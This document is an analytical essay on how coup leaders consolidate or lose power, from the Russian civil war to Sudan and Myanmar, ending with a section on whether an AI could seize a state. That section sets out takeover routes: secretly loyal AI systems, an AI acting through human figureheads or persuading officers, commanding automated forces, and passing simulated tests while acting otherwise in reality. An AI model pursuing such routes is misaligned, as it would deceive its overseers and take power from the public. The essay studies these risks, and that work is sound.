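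Amnesties and enemy advances were more effective at bringing deserters back. In the summer of 1919 the Whites, the conservative and nationalist armies led by former tsarist officers, advanced towards Moscow under General Anton Denikin. In July and August about 230,000 deserters returned to the Red Army from the Orel and Moscow military districts alone, in the region Denikin was threatening. Peasants there held much more land than in 1917, 28 per cent more in Orel province and 35 per cent more in the Moscow district, and they expected the Whites to give it back to the landowners.

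The officers Singh studied in Ghana mostly joined the side they expected to win. A peasant who did the same would have stayed away from the Reds that summer, since they were retreating. Expectations mattered here too, but the prospect of a White victory drove these men to resist it. People may behave like this when a war lasts for months and they have a lot to lose if one side wins. An officer in a coup, by contrast, may have only a few hours to choose and may expect to keep his job under either government.

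### Officers, commissars and police

Half-trained peasants needed experienced commanders, and almost all of those in Russia had served the tsar. Sumpf says that Trotsky, who ran the war effort, called on 50,000 of them. The historian Kavtaradze calculated that they made up 85 per cent of the commanders of fronts (groups of armies), 82 per cent of army commanders and 70 per cent of divisional commanders, figures repeated in Pygmy Wars' *Commanders in the Red Army*.

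The Bolsheviks had good reason to fear a coup by these men. They therefore placed a political commissar beside each commander and required both to sign orders, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Red Army* (2014). This stopped commanders from taking the army away from the party. The Military Revolutionary Committee had used the same method in October 1917 to take control of the Petrograd garrison from its commander. The party also had special units made up of its own members, which often worked alongside the troops of the Cheka, the political police.

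This was large-scale coup-proofing, and no general overthrew the Bolsheviks. The former tsarist officers were not especially disloyal either. In just over three months of 1919, Figes counts 60 reported cases of former tsarist officers going over to the enemy and 373 of other officers. These numbers don't give a rate without the size of each group, but 1914-1918-Online also concludes that the former tsarist officers deserted no more often than the others. A few of those who deserted did great damage because they had held such important posts. The system also did lasting harm by leaving the officer corps with little independence or cohesion, which 1914-1918-Online connects with Soviet defeats at the start of the Second World War.

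The government created the Cheka in December 1917 to fight counter-revolution and sabotage. After an attempt on Lenin's life in late August 1918, it began the Red Terror, a campaign of mass arrests and executions. The Cheka had its own troops, courts and prisons, and many senior Bolsheviks strongly objected to this "state within the state". It was probably more useful against rival parties in the cities than against the villages. In February and March 1921, for example, it arrested 2,000 Mensheviks.

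### Grain and revolt

The army and the cities needed food, but factories were making little that peasants wanted and money was losing its value. From May 1918 the government sent armed detachments to take grain, with help from committees of poor peasants. Sumpf says they met only 10 per cent of their targets, and fixed quotas in 1919 worked little better. Russia's urban population fell by at least half during the civil war, as workers joined the army or went to the countryside for food.

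Requisitioning fed the army that protected the government, but it also turned peasants against both. Historians estimate that 2 to 3 million people took part in peasant revolts. Many peasants who hated the Bolsheviks still fought for them because they feared a White victory, but the Bolsheviks could no longer count on that fear once the Whites had lost.

The most famous rebel leader, according to Sumpf, was Alexander Antonov, who had some 30,000 men in Tambov province, south-east of Moscow. To recover part of that one province, the government eventually sent 130,000 soldiers, more than four times the number of people who had taken part in seizing the capital. In March 1921 the sailors of Kronstadt, whose base had supplied thousands of men for the October rising, also rebelled and demanded free elections. The Red Army took about ten days to defeat them.

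The Bolsheviks used concessions as well as force to end the crisis and keep their monopoly of power. Lenin gave up an economic policy that they had defended for three years, replacing requisitioning with a lighter tax paid in produce and allowing peasants to sell what was left. In Tambov the authorities also distributed land and seed.

### The cost

The table sets the seizure of Petrograd beside the struggle to hold the country. The first column uses Trotsky's estimates for people and deaths.

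| | Seizing Petrograd | Holding Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About two days | About three years of major fighting |
| People | 25,000 to 30,000 at most | Nearly 5.5 million at the peak, including up to 700,000 fighters |
| Deaths | A few | Commonly 7 to 12 million, with some estimates higher |

The army at its peak was therefore 180 to 220 times as large as the force of October 1917. A fairer comparison counts only the army's active fighters, who were 23 to 28 times as numerous as that force. If the launching force was only the 7,500 to 15,500 people who occupied Petrograd's key points overnight, the active fighters of 1920 were 45 to 93 times as numerous.

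Estimates of the deaths vary so much because they cover different things. Totals of 7 million or more include civilians who died of hunger and disease as well as soldiers and victims of terror, and many of the higher ones also count deaths from the famine of 1921–22. Faulkner's *The Russian Civil War* gives about 15 million. Fighting can account for only a small part of any of these totals. Figes says that each side rarely had more than 100,000 men on a given front, that disease killed more people than battle did, and that civilians made up 91 per cent of the dead and wounded.

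Only some of these deaths resulted from the Bolsheviks' decision to hold on to power. White soldiers, Ukrainian nationalists and peasant bands also killed civilians, and the World War had already damaged the food supply and the railways. Some of the deaths would probably have happened under any government. But even if the Bolsheviks' decision caused only a tenth of the lowest total, that would be 700,000 deaths, compared with a handful in the seizure itself.

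### Why they won

The Bolsheviks always held Petrograd, Moscow and the land around them, where much of Russia's industry and many of its wartime military stores were. They could move troops between fronts by rail, as in the summer of 1918, when they sent forces from the western border to the Volga, while Denikin in the south and Admiral Alexander Kolchak in Siberia were some 2,000 miles apart. But central Russia was short of food and fuel, and Kerensky had lost power despite holding the same cities, railways and stores.

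The Bolsheviks' opponents were divided, which made holding Russia much easier. Kolchak came to power in Omsk, Siberia, in November 1918 through a coup against an anti-Bolshevik coalition that included Socialist Revolutionaries. Denikin quarrelled with the Cossacks who supplied many of his soldiers, and the Whites' slogan of "Russia one and indivisible" offended Ukrainians and other national minorities. These divisions don't fully explain the Bolshevik victory, because the Red Army was hardly united either, and its own peasants kept rebelling.

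Figes regards peasant attitudes as decisive. The Reds needed at least four times as many soldiers as the Whites to win, and sometimes ten or fifteen times as many, so they could win only by recruiting from the crowded villages of central Russia. Those villages supplied men whenever the Whites came close. This explains the timing of the Red recovery in 1919 better than geography does, since the Bolsheviks had held the same territory that spring, when they were losing.

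Terror helped the Bolsheviks silence organised opposition in the cities, but in the countryside it often produced more rebels. The Whites used terror too, so it can't easily explain why they lost.

Foreign intervention was limited. The Allies were tired of war and lost their main reason to intervene when Germany surrendered. France withdrew from Odessa in April 1919, and Britain sent Denikin supplies but no army. A large Allied force might have changed the outcome. Mawdsley thinks the most significant intervention was by Germany and its allies, and the Germans had left Lenin in power.

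Mawdsley credits both the Bolsheviks' social programme, which won them mass support, and the Red Army and the Cheka. That seems right, although the programme won the peasants' support mainly when the alternative was a White government. The peasants were defending land they had largely taken for themselves. The Bolsheviks contributed by approving these seizures in October 1917, which the Whites never convincingly did.

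### What they lost

The Bolsheviks' victory left parts of the old empire outside their control. Finland and Poland became independent and never returned to rule from Moscow, though Poland had a communist government under Soviet influence for four decades after the Second World War. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were independent until the Soviet Union annexed them in 1940, and regained independence in 1991. Poland defeated a Red Army that had hoped to carry the revolution into Germany, and kept western Ukraine and western Belarus until 1939. Romania held Bessarabia, most of which is now Moldova, until 1940. The Bolsheviks did recover most of Ukraine and, by the spring of 1921, Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan, but only by sending armies.

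Holding the capital did not make people on the empire's edges obey. Many of them no longer regarded any government in Petrograd or Moscow as theirs, and some had their own armies or foreign protectors.

### A cheap seizure or a decisive head start

The events of these years are consistent with two readings of October 1917. One is that the Bolsheviks seized Petrograd with few forces but gained very little by it, and then had to conquer Russia by ordinary warfare. The other is that the seizure decided the civil war in advance, because it gave them the means to fight it.

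The first reading is right about the forces needed to hold Russia. In the winter of 1917–18 the Bolsheviks seemed to control most of the country, but they lost huge areas as soon as 30,000 organised soldiers challenged them. They regained the territory only after building a mass army.

But the second reading explains why the Bolsheviks were the ones able to build it. In November 1917, while they were taking over ministries and arsenals, the future White army in the south consisted of a few volunteers. Volkov writes in *Volunteer Army* that these men were staying in an infirmary in the Don Cossack capital. The Bolsheviks had a year's start in the most populous part of the country. If they had waited until 1918 to seize power, they might have faced a government with its own army.

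Kolchak also took power with few forces, but he couldn't keep it. His coup in Omsk gave him an army, limited foreign recognition and a territory larger than Europe, and it counts as a success under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule. He lost Omsk within a year, and the Bolsheviks shot him in February 1920. Unlike the Bolsheviks, he didn't hold the central provinces, and he couldn't win over enough of the people he ruled.

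So the seizure of Petrograd was probably necessary for the Bolsheviks' victory but far from sufficient. Russia may have been harder to hold than most states are after a coup. The old army and police had collapsed before the Bolsheviks arrived, so they had much less to take over than General Chun did in South Korea. They also closed an elected assembly, took the peasants' grain and made peace on terms that enraged the officers, all within eight months. Plotters who take over a working army and change little else may provoke much less resistance.

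## What makes seized power last or collapse

Many coup leaders who inherit a working army and civil service still fall within a few years. Consolidating power, or making it last, means surviving three threats:

- **Other insiders**, including fellow plotters, who can stage a coup of their own.
- **The population and workforce**, who can protest, strike or ignore orders.
- **Outsiders**, such as foreign states and rebel armies.

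Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, traced 773 leaders who took power in non-democratic countries between 1950 and 2016. Adding up their categories gives 270 who lost power against their will:

| Who removed the leader | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders, by coup (149) or legal manoeuvre (19) | 168 | 62% |
| Protesters | 31 | 11% |
| Outsiders, by rebellion (28) or foreign action (24) | 52 | 19% |
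| Assassins | 19 | 7% |

Regime insiders were by far the greatest danger to dictators. Svolik (2012) found in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that more than two-thirds of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008 were removed by people inside the regime. Such counts probably understate the importance of ordinary people, because protests often work by persuading the army to remove the ruler, which may then be recorded as a coup.

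A measure against one threat can make another worse. For example, creating rival armed forces to prevent a coup can raise the risk of civil war. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that leaders open up their political systems when the public is the greater threat and tighten control when insiders are. These responses conflict, so a ruler who fears both groups at once has no obvious course.

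### How long coup leaders last

Leaders who come to power by coup stay for an average of about 5.4 years, excluding coups whose results lasted less than six months, according to Zhu (2024) in *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*. The typical leader's tenure may be much shorter, because a few very long reigns can raise the average. For example, if nine leaders lasted two years each and a tenth lasted 36, the average would be 5.4 years.

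Leaders who carried out a self-coup lasted about 10.8 years afterwards. Zhu's thesis, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, counts only self-coups that extended a leader's time in office, and lists 110 attempts from 1945 to 2024, of which 87 (79 per cent) succeeded. A sitting ruler already has officials and commanders in place and so doesn't have to rebuild a government. But presidents who feel weak may never try to overstay, so part of this long survival is probably a selection effect.

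Zhu also reports that 158 of the 308 leaders who entered office irregularly between 1945 and 2015 left irregularly too (51 per cent), compared with 213 of the 1,472 who entered by the normal rules (14.5 per cent). This comparison exaggerates the danger of coming to power by coup, because the second group includes the elected leaders of rich democracies, where coups hardly ever happen. A short stay in power is also not always a failure, since most successful coups in the decade after the Cold War led to competitive elections within five years.

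Sudduth and Bell separate coups that overthrow a whole regime from coups that only change the person at the top. Leaders who had overthrown a regime were less likely than other dictators to fall to a rebellion, a mass protest or another regime-changing coup, and this advantage lasted about eight or nine years. Sudduth and Bell's explanation is that everyone has just seen that the new ruler's supporters can beat a government. The victory didn't protect rulers from assassins, foreign powers or their own allies, who are the supporters that other challengers would have to defeat.

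An autocratic regime can survive the fall of its leader. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, lists 280 autocratic regimes and counts a regime as surviving if someone from the same leadership group takes over. Coups created 45 per cent of these regimes, according to *Paths to Power*, Al Majalla's review of the three scholars' later book. About half of the regime changes in the paper replaced one autocracy with another, so even removing the whole leadership group may not give people more say in who rules them.

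### The coup trap

Countries that have had one coup are more likely to have another, a pattern political scientists call the coup trap. Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, studied 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. Poor countries had far more coups, and a coup raised the chance of further coups even after accounting for income. Coups had little effect on later economic growth, so the trap doesn't seem to work by making countries poorer.

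Part of the pattern would appear even if no coup ever caused another. Suppose that ten fragile countries each have a 20 per cent chance of a coup every year and 90 stable ones have a 1 per cent chance. In an average year there are 2.9 coups, two of them in fragile countries. The chance that a country which has just had a coup will have another the next year is then

(2 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.01) / 2.9 = 0.14.

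For a country without a coup that year, the chance is about 0.026. The risk is therefore more than five times as high after a recent coup, but only because the countries that have coups were already fragile. Londregan and Poole allowed for income, but other differences between fragile and stable countries remain. In *The Coup Trap*, a short overview of this research, Brosio (2025) adds competitive elections to the features that affect the risk and argues that countries stay in danger until such features change.

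A coup could also cause the next one directly, by showing other officers that a coup can work and by weakening the new ruler's claim that soldiers have a duty to obey the government. But Sudduth's study of purges found that dictators who came to power by coup were less likely than other dictators to lose it by coup for about the first three years. Their risk started low and rose quickly. This finding and Londregan and Poole's can both be right, because a coup may give its leader a few safe years and still leave the country less stable for decades. Londregan and Poole compare countries with and without coups, while Sudduth compares dictators with one another.

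### Why plotters can't trust one another

Before a coup, the plotters need one another, and each can ask for a share of power in return for taking part. Afterwards one of them usually becomes head of state and controls promotions, budgets and the police. He could use these to get rid of the others, and no court would stop him. The heads of the armed services who seized power in Chile in 1973 planned to take turns as president, but General Augusto Pinochet took control and ruled until 1990.

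The allies' main protection is that they can stage another coup. In the model in Svolik's earlier article, *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, this threat deters a ruler from taking more than his share. The deterrent is crude because a coup is also dangerous for the allies, and they can't always tell whether a new appointment is routine or the start of a power grab. A ruler who moves in small steps may never give them a clear enough reason to act.

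Many purges are public, though. Saddam Hussein accused officers of disloyalty by name, in front of their colleagues. Sudduth's model explains why allies may tolerate a purge they can all see.

Let p₁ be the chance that the allies could overthrow the ruler now, and p₂ their chance later if he leaves them alone. A purge of size c reduces the later chance to p₂/(1 + c). The allies therefore tolerate the purge as long as waiting leaves them no worse off than striking at once:

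p₂/(1 + c) ≥ p₁, which means c ≤ p₂/p₁ − 1.

Suppose the allies have a 20 per cent chance of overthrowing the ruler just after the coup, when he looks unbeatable, but would have a 50 per cent chance a few years later. He can carry out a purge of size 1.5, which divides their later chance by 2.5 and so keeps it at 20 per cent, and they have no reason to resist. If their chances were 50 per cent now and 20 per cent later, waiting would reduce their chance of success, and they would strike whether he purged anyone or not.

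In the model, the ruler must also pay his allies at least what they could expect to gain from a coup. If a successful coup is worth 0.8 of the country's spoils to them and their chance of success is 50 per cent, he must pay them 0.4 (0.5 × 0.8). If a purge cuts that chance to 20 per cent, he must pay only 0.16. He therefore carries out the purge if it costs him less than the 0.24 it saves.

Sudduth's data on 438 authoritarian leaders from 1969 to 2003 fit this timing. For about their first six years in power, leaders who took power by coup were more likely than other dictators to purge officers. Counting each leader's years separately, 320 included a purge, and in 303 of those the victims were not simply men with ties to the previous government. (Sudduth left out officers who had fought against the coup, which raises this share.) Waiting can still end badly for the allies. Gaafar Nimeiry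 took power in Sudan in 1969 and dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of them later attempted a coup, but other officers refused to join, and Nimeiry had him executed.

Rulers can't purge everyone, because somebody has to run the army and the ministries. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) describe a common view among researchers that dictators have to share power to keep any support beyond their inner circle. Dictators do this through arrangements such as ruling parties, cabinet posts and legislatures. These arrangements make a ruler's promises to allies easier to trust if they help the allies act together when the ruler breaks a promise.

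The size and unity of the ruling group also matter. Geddes, Wright and Frantz argue that a ruler whose allies are split into factions can bargain with each separately. If he needs only three of five factions, each knows that he can replace it and settles for less. A large group may also resist badly because everyone hopes that someone else will take the risk. But *Coups* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, finds in theory that small and medium-sized ruling groups are the most prone to coups, because coups become likely when members get little out of supporting the ruler. So a group size that makes it easy for a ruler to take power from his allies may not be the safest for him.

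### Surviving a failed coup

A failed coup can leave a ruler stronger. *The Rush To Personalize*, by Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, covers dictatorships in 114 countries from 1946 to 2010. It measures how far power lies with one person on an index from 0 to 1, which combines eight signs, such as whether the dictator promotes officers for loyalty and has his own armed guard. The index rose by an average of 0.06 in years when a dictator survived a coup attempt, between six and seven times the average rise of 0.009 in other years.

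Timoneda and colleagues think this happens because a coup attempt forces people to take sides. The ruler learns whom to remove, and the insiders who stayed loyal fear that a rival faction could replace them, so they accept measures they would normally resist. Failed assassinations and new civil wars, which usually come from outside the regime, did not have this effect.

In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi at first governed with a council of 12 officers, and by 1974 he seemed to be losing influence. After some of the officers backed a failed coup in 1975, he cut the council to five members, and two years later he abolished it. He then filled sensitive army posts with members of his tribe and family, and ruled until the 2011 civil war, in which he was killed.

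The effect was weaker over longer periods, at about 0.04 to 0.06, and statistically uncertain. Causation may also run partly the other way, because officers sometimes attempt a coup when they see a ruler starting to take their power. Measures that protect a ruler from his colleagues may also reduce his support among the lower ranks. Ben Hammou, writing on allAfrica, argues that juntas like Niger's create discontent in their own ranks when they centralise power but keep losing to insurgents.

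### Berlin, March 1920

The Kapp Putsch is the best-known case of a population refusing to work for a new government. Germany's elected government had ordered a naval brigade of about 5,000 men to disband. Instead, on 13 March 1920, it marched into Berlin on behalf of General Walther von Lüttwitz and Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official. Senior army officers declined to fight the brigade, and the ministers fled, eventually reaching Stuttgart. Kapp declared himself chancellor.

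The trade unions and the Social Democrats called a general strike, which perhaps 12 million people joined. Berlin lost its trams, electricity, gas and much of its water. Senior civil servants wouldn't take Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He threatened to execute strike leaders but didn't dare. He held the government buildings for four days but hardly governed, and on 17 March he resigned and fled.

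Kapp's coup also failed for reasons other than the strike. Most commanders outside Berlin had been waiting to see who would win, and by the last day some of the troops and police in the city had turned against him. The strike probably helped to decide them, since Kapp couldn't get the electricity back on and looked likely to lose. The old government was also still operating in Stuttgart, so officials could expect it to return, pay their wages and ask what they had done in its absence.

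The outcome of a strike against a new regime depends on which side can hold out longer. Kapp had almost no money when he seized Berlin in 1920, and the officials who refused to work for him could wait for the ousted government to return. The officials who struck against the Bolsheviks in Petrograd in 1917 had no such government to wait for, and their money ran out.

The elected government returned, but it was not much safer. It sent the army, including units that had sympathised with Kapp, to crush an armed workers' rising in the Ruhr. The governing parties lost their majority in June. Few of the plotters went to prison, and Kapp died in custody in 1922 while awaiting trial.

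### Myanmar after 2021

Myanmar's people tried to defeat a coup with mass strikes. On 1 February 2021 the army under General Min Aung Hlaing arrested the country's elected leaders, including Aung San Suu Kyi, whose party had just won a landslide. Within days, doctors, teachers, railway workers and bank staff walked out. Many banks closed for weeks, and the economy shrank by nearly a fifth that year.

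The junta survived the strike. Its soldiers fired on crowds, and it dismissed more than 100,000 teachers and other state employees. Very few senior officers changed sides. The army also owned companies and controlled the income from offshore gas, which needed few workers and kept bringing in foreign currency while much of the country was at a standstill. Kapp had neither a united army nor income that strikers couldn't cut off.

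But the killing turned many protesters into fighters. They joined ethnic armies that had been at war with the state for decades, and from October 2023 these groups overran dozens of towns and a regional army headquarters. Although the junta had managed without the teachers, it needed soldiers, so in February 2024 it began conscripting young people, many of whom fled abroad.

Chinese help then slowed the army's decline. China pressed rebel groups near its border to stop fighting, and one handed the city of Lashio back to the army in 2025. Between December 2025 and January 2026 the army held elections without Suu Kyi's party and without voting in many areas outside its control. A party loyal to the army won, and the new parliament made Min Aung Hlaing president. He has held power for more than five years but has never controlled the whole country.

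### Sudan after 2021

In Sudan, the threat to the coup leader came from his partner in the coup. The dictator Omar al-Bashir had built up a militia, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), partly to protect himself from his own army. In April 2019, after months of protests, the army and the RSF removed him together. They shared power with civilians until 25 October 2021, when the army's commander, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seized full control with the support of the RSF's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti.

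Sudan's new rulers faced constant demonstrations, and donors suspended aid. In December 2022 the rulers agreed to return power to civilians, which raised the question of when the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) would become part of the army. The army wanted the merger within about two years, while the RSF's commander, Hemedti, wanted it within ten. War between the army and the RSF began in Khartoum on 15 April 2023, and each side accused the other of starting it.

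Sudduth's model is about a ruler and his allies, but it describes Hemedti's position well. His chance of winning a fight was as good as it would ever be, because integration would have put his men under Burhan's officers, and Burhan had no way to guarantee any promise of a safe future. Burhan had a similar reason not to wait, since the RSF was recruiting quickly and would be harder to beat if the merger never happened. When two partners each have an army and expect to grow weaker by waiting, it is very hard to write an agreement that both will keep.

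The army won back Khartoum in March 2025. The RSF set up a rival government in the west and in October 2025 captured El Fasher, the army's last major base in Darfur. By the end of that year the country was in effect divided, and the heaviest fighting had moved to Kordofan, the region between the territories held by the two sides. About 12 million people had fled their homes.

### Guinea-Bissau after November 2025

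Guinea-Bissau's officers have so far held power much more easily. They took over on 26 November 2025, before officials could announce the results of the presidential and parliamentary elections. General Horta N'Tam became head of state and promised to hand power to civilians within a year. allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report on the anniversary, describes repression of parties and civil society instead. The authorities partly lifted a ban on political activity on 24 November 2026, but the main party leaders remain in exile. The elections due on 6 December have been postponed indefinitely.

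President Embaló announced his own overthrow. The opposition suspected that he had arranged it to avoid losing the election, but he denies doing so. A new constitution that greatly strengthened the presidency seemed to support the suspicion. But when Embaló said he would come home and run again, the authorities replied that the country wasn't safe enough for a vote. They then removed his associates from the army, the government and the civil service.

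If Embaló did have an arrangement with the officers, they broke it once they no longer needed him. Otherwise, this was an ordinary purge of the old president's men. Either way, the officers faced little threat in a single year in power. There was no rival army or general strike, and their best-known opponents were abroad. A year is also too short to show that they have consolidated power, since the average coup leader lasts more than five years.

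### Conditions that recur

Five conditions help explain these outcomes. Some depend more than others on a ruler's need for people to work for him and obey him.

| Condition for lasting power | Where it mattered | Does it depend on needing people? |
|---|---|---|
| The armed forces obey one leader | Sudan's had two, and Myanmar's stayed united | Yes, because soldiers can follow someone else |
| Allies can't or won't remove the ruler | Gaddafi after 1975 | Yes, as long as he needs allies to command the army and run the state |
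| Officials and workers carry on, or the ruler can outlast them | Kapp fell, while Myanmar's junta survived | Yes, though income such as Myanmar's gas reduces the need |
| No rival government seems likely to return | Kapp's opponents in Stuttgart | Mostly, because it affects whom people choose to obey |
| Foreign powers help or stay away | China in Myanmar | No |

The first three limit what a ruler can do to the people he relies on. Machines that could replace those people, as Forethought predicts AI will, would weaken those limits. Myanmar suggests that the limits don't all weaken at the same time. Gas income let the junta do without much of its civilian workforce, but the junta still had to conscript soldiers. A ruler who could replace workers but not troops would still be exposed to a coup, and insiders bring down dictators more often than anyone else does.

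Foreign armies would be just as dangerous to a ruler who needed nobody's labour. So would a rebel force with its own territory and weapons, because it can attack instead of withdrawing its work or obedience.

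## Whether an AI could take power as coup plotters do

As far as anyone knows, no AI has tried to seize a state, and no coup plotter has used AI in place of human supporters. Writers who think this could change argue by comparison with human plotters. The comparison fits takeovers that would still depend on people changing sides much better than it fits those that would not.

### From war to coups

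In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, argued that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat all of humanity in a war if they acted together. He reasoned that training the first such system would take so much computing power that its owner could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the size of the US armed forces. Karnofsky thought these copies could earn money, recruit human allies and gain control of weapons. He expected them, like people planning a revolution, to wait until they could win together.

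Karnofsky's AI wins because its side is enormous. The argument from coups asks for less, since it would let a small force win.

Forethought's report of April 2025 is about coups by people. It considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as planning, hacking and weapons design, and describes three dangers:

- **Loyalty to one person.** A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
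- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside an AI company could train systems that seem to serve the public but really work for him, and have them pass this loyalty on to the systems they help to build.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have much better AI than everyone else.

When he announced the report, Davidson wrote that its routes to a coup largely carry over to an AI that takes power for itself. Some routes carry over better than others. Hacking into military robots would work the same way whether a person or an AI did it, but a president who tells robots to obey him is using an office that an AI doesn't hold.

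Forethought's historical evidence for small forces is in a footnote, which takes three cases from De Bruin's 2020 book, all involving forces smaller than a battalion. In Gabon 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba in February 1964 (Forethought misdates the coup to 1963), in Dahomey (now Benin) 60 soldiers deposed President Christophe Soglo in 1967, and in Ghana ten soldiers carried out the coup of 1981. But Gabon is a poor example because French troops put M'Ba back in office within about two days. The coup therefore failed under Powell and Thyne's rule, which requires plotters to hold power for at least seven days.

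Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compares a sudden AI takeover with Chile's coup of 1973. The armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende six months after his coalition won 44 per cent of the vote, up from 36 per cent in 1970, and military rule lasted 17 years. Chin takes the coup to show that an established system can quickly lose control to a powerful group with different aims, and that this is hard to prevent or reverse. Chin acknowledges that people carried out the whole coup, but finds it conceivable that an AI could coordinate something similar remotely.

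The coup in Chile shows how fast a government can fall and how little protection votes may give it. It is weaker evidence of how an AI could topple one, because an AI would start without two advantages that Allende's opponents had. They included the heads of the armed services, who already commanded the troops. They could also point to a resolution that the Chamber of Deputies had passed three weeks earlier, accusing his government of breaking the constitution.

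### Three routes

| Route | What it keeps from past coups | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to seize power | A human leader, often with a lawful office | Some or all of his supporters |
| An AI works through human allies or a figurehead | Defections, acquiescence and a human face | The plotter |
| An AI commands automated forces | Surprise, and perhaps inaction by everyone else | The plotter and the soldiers |

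These routes can merge. A president might stage a coup with robots he believes are loyal and then lose power to them.

### People who use AI

Davidson tells Filan that a head of state could do this fairly simply. He could argue in public that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, as earlier weapons did, and use the power he already has to get his way. He would not need secrecy or brilliant advice. This would be a self-coup, and most self-coups in Zhu's data succeeded.

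The head of an AI company would find a coup harder, because he would have to hide his systems' loyalty. Someone might discover it years later by testing a stored copy with better methods, or by finding traces in the training records. Armies also use many specialised systems rather than copies of one model, and Davidson thinks it might be impossible for one person to secretly control them all. An AI that tried to make military systems secretly loyal to itself would face most of the same obstacles.

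AI could also help with the kind of bluff Singh describes. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers consult the same AI adviser, and plotters use it to tell them all at once that the army supports the coup. If officers know that their colleagues use the same adviser, this could create common knowledge, as a national broadcast can. But officers should give the message less weight than a victory announcement from a general who shows his face, because he takes a personal risk that an AI adviser does not. Officers who can still telephone one another could also find out that the message is wrong.

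A forum post, *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, argues that AI has already reduced the number of people a coup needs. It concerns Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was at first given only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. A small group with such a model could disrupt important computer systems faster and with less expertise. According to the post, control over access to such models is a more immediate danger than an AI seizing power by itself.

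But disruption is only part of a coup. Niger's rebels silenced state television in August 2026 but had no message to broadcast in its place, and they lost. Hackers who shut down a ministry would still need officials to obey whoever the hackers wanted in charge once the computers came back on.

### An AI behind human allies

An AI that worked through people would need the same defections as any other plotter. It would have to persuade, pay, threaten or deceive people in the right positions, such as the commander of a palace guard.

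Davidson was surprised by how persuasive AI had already become. Speaking from memory, he described a study in which AI-written posts did about as well as those of the best human contributors on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Filan thought the research would remain unpublished because it broke the forum's rules. Davidson expected skill at political strategy to come later, since it is harder to train. Changing someone's opinion online is also much easier than getting a colonel to risk execution. If Singh is right, a plotter would gain less from changing officers' opinions than from changing what they expect one another to do.

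A human figurehead would solve several problems for the AI. A general can supply the authority that soldiers look for, and he can make a claim of victory believable by visibly taking a personal risk. Officers who thought they were joining his coup would make the same calculations as officers in past coups, even if an AI had planned it.

After the coup, the AI would depend on a new ruler with his own ambitions. He would control appointments and the police, and might try to have the AI switched off. Human plotters also risk being pushed aside by one another, as General Pinochet's colleagues were in Chile. The AI might be in a stronger position than they were if the ruler relied on it for everything. He would also have trouble finding people to check what it was doing, since most of those qualified might oppose his rule. This is a guess, because such a relationship has no precedent.

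### An AI with automated forces

An AI that commanded enough robots and drones would not need anyone to defect. The case that it would win therefore rests on its military strength rather than on the evidence from coups. Such an AI would resemble a conqueror whose army was already inside the country when the fighting began.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists ways control of an automated army could change hands, including political subversion, hidden backdoors and cyber-warfare. It also considers the possibility that someone other than a government builds a new automated army from scratch. In all but the last case, people would first have to build the machines and let them act without human approval. The AI would then take over an existing army, much as General Chun used a command that his government had created for other reasons.

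Most armies would automate gradually, so the history of coups would still be partly relevant. Filan suggested that a plotter would struggle if military AI systems were as varied as people. Davidson replied that it would be enough if 10 per cent of the systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing by default in a constitutional crisis.

He gets the idea of a decisive minority from Singh, but his machines would stand aside because their developers had trained them to. Singh's officers wait because they don't know who will win, and news can change their minds. The plotter would not need to bluff the machines, and a president could not rally them by appearing on television.

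The example depends on nearly all of the 90 per cent staying inactive. Suppose that all units are equally strong and close enough to fight. If a plotter controls a share a of the forces, the others match him once the share of them that resists reaches

a/(1 − a).

| Share the plotter controls | Share of the other forces that must resist to match him |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 43% |
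| 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 100% |

A plotter with 10 per cent of the forces would be in trouble if just one in nine of the rest resisted, while one with 40 per cent could be outnumbered only if more than two-thirds did. If the remaining forces are human, Singh's theory is still relevant to whether they resist, but it matters less as the plotter's share grows. If he has more than half, the rest could not match him in numbers even if all of them fought.

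Designing military AI to do nothing in a constitutional crisis would therefore help anyone who had secretly prepared some of the machines to act, even if the developers thought it was the cautious choice.

### Orders that people refuse

Soldiers have often stopped a seizure of power by obeying slowly or not at all, as in Seoul in 2024. Robots given the same orders might have cleared parliament before it could vote to lift martial law. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war in the past, and asks whether military AI could allow for the kind of disobedience people have sometimes shown.

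Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders, but Forethought points out that the law may be unclear when it matters most, for instance when a president and a parliament both claim to be acting legally. An AI that deferred to a court or committee would let that body stage a coup. An AI that read the law literally might accept a loophole that no human soldier would take seriously, and a leader could use powerful AI to search for such loopholes.

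Before giving an AI system weapons, a government can put it through a thousand realistic simulated coups to see what it does, which it can't do with a colonel. The results would be reassuring only if the system couldn't tell the tests from a real coup.

### Would people resist a machine more than a general?

In an ordinary coup, officers are reluctant to kill their compatriots and usually expect a place in the government whichever side wins. They would have no such reason to spare a robot, and robots might not hesitate to fire on them. A fight would therefore be more likely if an AI openly claimed power than in an ordinary coup.

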